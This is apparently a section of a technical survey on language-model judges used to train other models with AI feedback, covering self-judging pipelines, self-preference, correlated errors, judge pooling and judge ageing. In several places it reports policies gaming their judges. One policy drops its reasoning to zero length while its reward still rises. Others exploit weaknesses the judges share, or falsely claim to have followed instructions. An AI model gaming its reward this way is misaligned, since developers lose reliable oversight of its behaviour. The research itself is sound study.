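Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced AI feedback on a large scale, used two judges in sequence. The first was a chat model that received a conversation, two responses labeled "A" and "B", and a written principle. The probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" became a soft label. The second was a preference model with a scalar output, trained on these labels and on human labels for helpfulness, which supplied the reward for training the policy. When the chat model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were so close to 0% or 100% that the researchers clamped them between 40% and 60%.

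Small encoders later became popular for labelling. In *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen had a policy write five responses to each prompt, used the DeBERTa-based judge PairRM to rank them, and trained the policy on the best and worst. They later switched to an 8-billion-parameter decoder with a trained head and reported better policies. That judge is about 20 times as large as PairRM, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of attention. PairRM also labelled a fixed set of responses rather than scoring a policy during training.

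The largest recent pipelines use generative judges. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping scalar reward models for tasks that a program can't check. Instead, the policy network judges responses against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write responses and to judge them. DeepSeek argues that the model's reasoning ability makes its scores robust, and that it needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The description gives no measurements for either claim. The larger version of the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so using one network for both jobs also means the developer doesn't need a second model of that size.

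Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, also judges its own responses, comparing them in pairs using several sets of rubrics, including one meant to prevent reward hacking. The developers first used preference data to train the model to judge. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating the judge with responses to problems that a program can check, to keep its judgments on open-ended requests tied to some objective evidence. They also check separately for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

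Agnihotri and Kapoor describe the judge for the later Kimi K3 as an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They point out that none of these developers reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated. GRPO, which DeepSeek used, subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so errors in the offset and scale of the scores cancel. Kimi K2's update only subtracts the average, so errors in scale still affect it.

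Smaller projects often use an existing chat model and have it judge one criterion at a time. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, uses a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to score each criterion from 0 to 4. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini judges each criterion. Scoring criteria separately reduces ties, since ten equally weighted criteria scored from 0 to 4 allow 41 different totals.

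### A judge trained to match ratings

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of a judge. It describes a policy for English and eight Indian languages, built by the Indian company Gnani.AI. The company trained a generative judge and optimized an experimental version of the policy against it, but the released version was trained only on rewards that a program can check.

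The judge started from Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. It reasons about two responses, rates the helpfulness of each and then ranks them. Another Google model, Gemini Flash, labelled the preferences in the Indian-language data. Each pair appeared in both orders during training. A correct ranking earned the judge 4 points, and the reward also included a "calibration" term:

calibration = −1.2 × H(error in ranking) − 0.6 × (H(error in first rating) + H(error in second rating)),

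where H is the Huber loss, half the squared error for small errors and a linear penalty for large ones. Suppose a verdict picks the right response but misses the strength of the preference by one point and one of the ratings by one point. It earns 4 − 0.6 − 0.3, or 3.1, while an exact verdict earns 4. The difference gives the judge something to learn even when all its sampled verdicts favour the same response, which happened in 78% of groups.

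The term rewards the judge for matching the size of the label's ratings, not for stating accurate probabilities, so it isn't calibration in the usual sense. If Gemini Flash overrates long answers, a judge that overrates them by the same amount receives the full reward.

On RM-Bench, the judge scored 90.8%, against 87.3% for a generative judge with 235 billion parameters. Most of the lead came from the hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more polished (86.4% against 77.4%). Raj and colleagues haven't checked the judge against human preferences in Indian languages. Because the judge writes out its reasoning, it can also run out of tokens before giving a verdict, which can't happen with a linear head. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, some of the judge's responses were cut off this way, and its JudgeBench score fell from 88.3% to 83.7%.

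The pipeline saves compute during policy training by arranging 16 responses in a ring and comparing only neighbours. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. Each response appears once in the first slot and once in the second, so a constant position bias cancels out. But each response is compared with only two of the other 15, so a mediocre response between two bad ones can look good.

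Training against this judge raised the policy's score by 13.2 points on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But scores for extracting short answers from a passage fell by 24 to 38 points. The policy still found the answers but put them in full sentences, which lowered their word overlap with the reference. The failure in translation into English was more serious, because the policy often copied the source text instead of translating it. The share of its output in the right script dropped from 98.6% to 24.5%.

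Raj and colleagues used a judge that never saw the policy's hidden reasoning. When they added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, the average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score kept improving. They settled on a penalty that applies only when the reasoning exceeds a generous length limit.

Training the policy to match the next-word probabilities of its earlier version recovered 81% of the losses on the six tasks that had deteriorated and kept most of the gains in code and mathematics. Averaging the weights of the two versions recovered about half as much of the loss in answer extraction as this training did.

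Mixing in other rewards had worked less well. A program that marks answers right or wrong was meant to score 30% of prompts, but its real share was closer to 20% because the pipeline discarded groups in which all 16 answers were correct. The policy can't learn from those groups, and if it solves a problem 95% of the time, they make up 44% of the total for that problem. The pipeline discarded 35% to 49% of the program-scored groups this way and none of the judged ones.

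### What adoption can show

These pipelines show that a generative judge can help train a strong model, but their developers don't report how a scalar model or an encoder would have done in its place. Several of the generative judge's advantages are unrelated to reliability. A policy that judges itself is already loaded on the hardware. A chat model accepts a new rubric as plain text, while a classifier may need new labels and retraining.

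Capability is another reason, and it does affect reliability. Developers most need a judge for tasks such as long proofs and research reports, which a small encoder probably can't assess. But this favours large pretrained models in general. A linear head on the same backbone would have access to the same knowledge, though it couldn't reason in writing.

### Families, lineage and self-preference

A judge may share the policy's mistakes when the two are the same model or related models. Models are related if they share a base network or if one learned from text or labels that the other produced, so a model's name doesn't always reveal its relatives. For example, a Qwen model trained on GPT-5 outputs belongs to the Qwen family by name and architecture, but is also related to GPT-5 through its training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three relationships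 between a judge and the model that generated a policy's training data: they can be the same model, one can inherit from the other, or both can belong to the same family. The study trained student models on outputs from different generators and found that judges favoured the students of related generators.

Judges also tend to favour their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognizing their own writing preferred it more strongly. Some of this preference may be justified, since a strong model's answer is often the better one. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this on tasks with known answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). They found that much of the preference was justified, but that models also favoured their own answers when those were wrong.

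People who run evaluations already take precautions. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), a study of AI-written economics papers, describes a tournament whose organizers chose a Gemini judge because it wasn't an Anthropic model. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

The bias doesn't always show up. *RealCADBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-aided design, used Kimi K2.6 to judge six systems. The judge ranked GPT-5.5 first in both runs, and ranked its own relative, Kimi K3, third in the first run and second in the second. These placements alone don't rule out bias, because Kimi K3 might have deserved a lower place. GPT-5.5, used as a second judge, provided stronger evidence by agreeing with Kimi K2.6 on the order of 14 of 15 pairs, so the Kimi judge can have moved Kimi K3 by at most one place relative to GPT-5.5's ranking. Six systems are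 a small sample, and the comparison can't reveal a bias that both judges share.

The effect of self-preference in RLAIF depends on how developers use the judge's scores. If a judge selects training data from several models, it can fill the dataset with responses from related models. In GRPO, every response in a group comes from the same policy, so a bonus they all share cancels out. Self-preference does harm when the bonus varies within the group and the most familiar-sounding response gets a larger one than a better response.

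### Shared errors

Errors that judge and policy have in common are harder to remove. If both believe the same false statement, the judge will reward the policy for repeating it. To measure such overlap, one has to allow for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often just by being right. A simple correction is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.69. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by using the models' probabilities and by checking whether two wrong models choose the same wrong answer. They found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled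 them, even after accounting for accuracy, and that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

This research mostly compares chat models, which all have similar architectures, so it doesn't show whether an encoder would make more independent errors. An encoder might, because it learns a different pretraining task. But most of the recent encoder judges discussed earlier learned from decoders' verdicts, and a student model can inherit its teacher's mistakes whatever its architecture.

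Suppose a decoder is wrong on 10% of pairs, and an encoder trained on its verdicts disagrees with it on a random 5%. The encoder repeats 95% of the decoder's errors and adds some of its own, so it is wrong on 14% of pairs. Both are wrong together on 9.5% of pairs, compared with 1.4% if their errors were independent, and κ between their errors is 0.76. The errors that the encoder doesn't share with the decoder all come from failing to copy its verdicts, so they add little useful independence.

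Real disagreements between a small encoder and its teacher would be systematic. The encoder can easily learn any bias its teacher has toward long or well-formatted answers, but it may fail to learn sound judgments that depend on rare knowledge.

The policy-training experiments with gpt-oss-120b indirectly suggest that training data matters. All the judges were Qwen3 decoders, but only those trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning seemed to share its weaknesses. A study could isolate the effect of architecture by training an encoder and a decoder on the same human labels, repeating this with labels from a decoder, and measuring κ in each case. None of the studies discussed here did this.

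An unrelated judge doesn't prevent every problem either. The Indian-language policy came from an NVIDIA network made mostly of recurrent and expert layers, while its judge was a Google model. The policy still learned to wrap short answers in sentences.

### Pooling several judges

Combining judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If n judges have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the error variance by

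ρ + (1 − ρ) / n.

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 reduce the variance to 55% of its original value, while ten independent judges would reduce it to 10%. Adding more judges with the same correlation couldn't reduce it below 50%.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate judges' shared errors from true quality without labelled data. They model the judges' scores as the result of a hidden quality factor and other hidden factors, such as length or style, that affect many judges at once, and they allow for direct links between particular judges. One version, CARE-SVD, uses the correlations between pairs of judges. The other, CARE-Tensor, finds three groups of judges whose scores appear independent once the hidden factors are known, and uses the relationships among all three groups.

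Zhao and colleagues tested pools of 11 to 20 language models, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows percent accuracy on the six tasks with a yes-or-no label or a preference.

| Task | Plain average | Best of seven earlier methods | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 55.1 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| Toxic comments | 69.0 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
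| PKU, better response | 72.6 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer response | 71.7 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP preferences | 63.4 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 68.3 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beats the plain average on all six tasks and the best earlier method on five, while CARE-SVD does worse than the plain average on three of them. Zhao and colleagues used CARE-SVD for numerical ratings, where it had the lowest error on all six datasets. On UltraFeedback, it reduced error by 26.8% compared with majority voting, which is their headline figure, and by 9% compared with the plain average.

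Judges can have overlapping weaknesses. In one test, the responses contained only a fragment, such as "Thought process:" or a semicolon. Although the judges had the correct answer, a majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of these responses. CARE-Tensor accepted no responses for two of the six fragments, but 37% to 50% for the other four.

By default, CARE assumes that the hidden factor explaining the most shared variation among the judges is quality. If the judges' strongest common tendency is to reward length, CARE could treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to guard against this. The risk may be greater in RLAIF, because a weakness the judges share accounts for more of the variation in scores as a policy learns to exploit it. The tests used fixed responses, so they don't show how well CARE would work during policy training.

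Zhao and colleagues also added judges that weren't neural networks but short programs that check features such as structure or readability. On one dataset, CARE kept improving until it had eight of these programs, when its error was 15.2% lower than that of majority voting. This suggests that a very different kind of judge can add new information. But GPT-4o wrote the programs, so they may still share some criteria for quality with language models. The main experiments don't compare pools of encoders with pools of decoders.

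### How judges age

A judge can also become less reliable because the responses it grades change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, 2026) trained judges on responses from weaker models and tested them on responses from stronger ones. On DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems, the weaker models solved 17% to 26% of problems and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model, and the accuracy measure accounted for the order in which the judge saw them.

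The groups that Singh and colleagues call older and newer are better described as weaker and stronger, since one of the "older" models came out in October 2024, a month after two of the "newer" ones. The judges were all decoders that could explain their verdicts, so the results don't show whether other architectures age differently.

For all three backbones and all three training methods, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points when judges trained on weaker models' responses assessed stronger ones. The next table shows the accuracy of judges trained with DPO, in percentage points relative to the original judge's accuracy on weaker responses, calculated from the differences that Singh and colleagues report. "Retrained" judges learned only from stronger responses, while "updated" judges started as the original judge and then learned from stronger responses.

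| Backbone | Original, stronger responses | Retrained, stronger responses | Updated, stronger responses | Retrained, weaker responses | Updated, weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.5 | +1.5 | −2.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.6 | +2.7 | −1.5 | +0.7 | −1.1 |
| Mistral-24B | −3.2 | +1.2 | −2.5 | −2.3 | −1.7 |

Retraining raised the judges' accuracy on stronger responses by 4.3 to 7.0 points, usually with little loss of accuracy on weaker ones. The retrained judges did better on the stronger responses than on the weaker ones, so the stronger responses aren't simply harder to judge. The original judges must have learned cues that suit weaker models' mistakes. Judges that learned only by imitating correct judgments gained much less from new data, between 0.3 and 2.0 points.

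Singh and colleagues conclude that updating an existing judge works nearly as well as retraining it. In their chart, retraining keeps an advantage of only 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points for the three backbones, but their other results imply 3.7, 4.2 and 3.7 points, as the table shows. The charted values almost exactly match the updated judge's gain over the original (3.3, 0.1 and 0.7), so the chart probably shows that gain instead. If so, updating recovered about half of the benefit of retraining for one backbone and very little for the other two.

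The paper's claim that larger judges benefit more from new data has a similar problem. The text reports a 7.6-point gain for Mistral-24B under DPO, but the chart shows 4.4, which is less than the 7.0 for the much smaller Llama judge. The chart's value also fits the paper's other figures.

During a short training run, a judge's ageing may not matter much. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy improved by less than 5 points on MATH500, far less than the gap between the two groups of models here. Ageing matters more when developers reuse a judge for their next, stronger model. A policy that judges itself partly avoids this problem because its judging can improve along with its responses, but it is also the judge most likely to share the policy's errors.

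In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also less accurate on new questions than on new responses to questions from their training data, by up to 10.2 points. Someone evaluating a finished model often can't know the questions in advance, but in RLAIF the developer chooses the policy's training prompts and could train the judge on labelled responses to those prompts.
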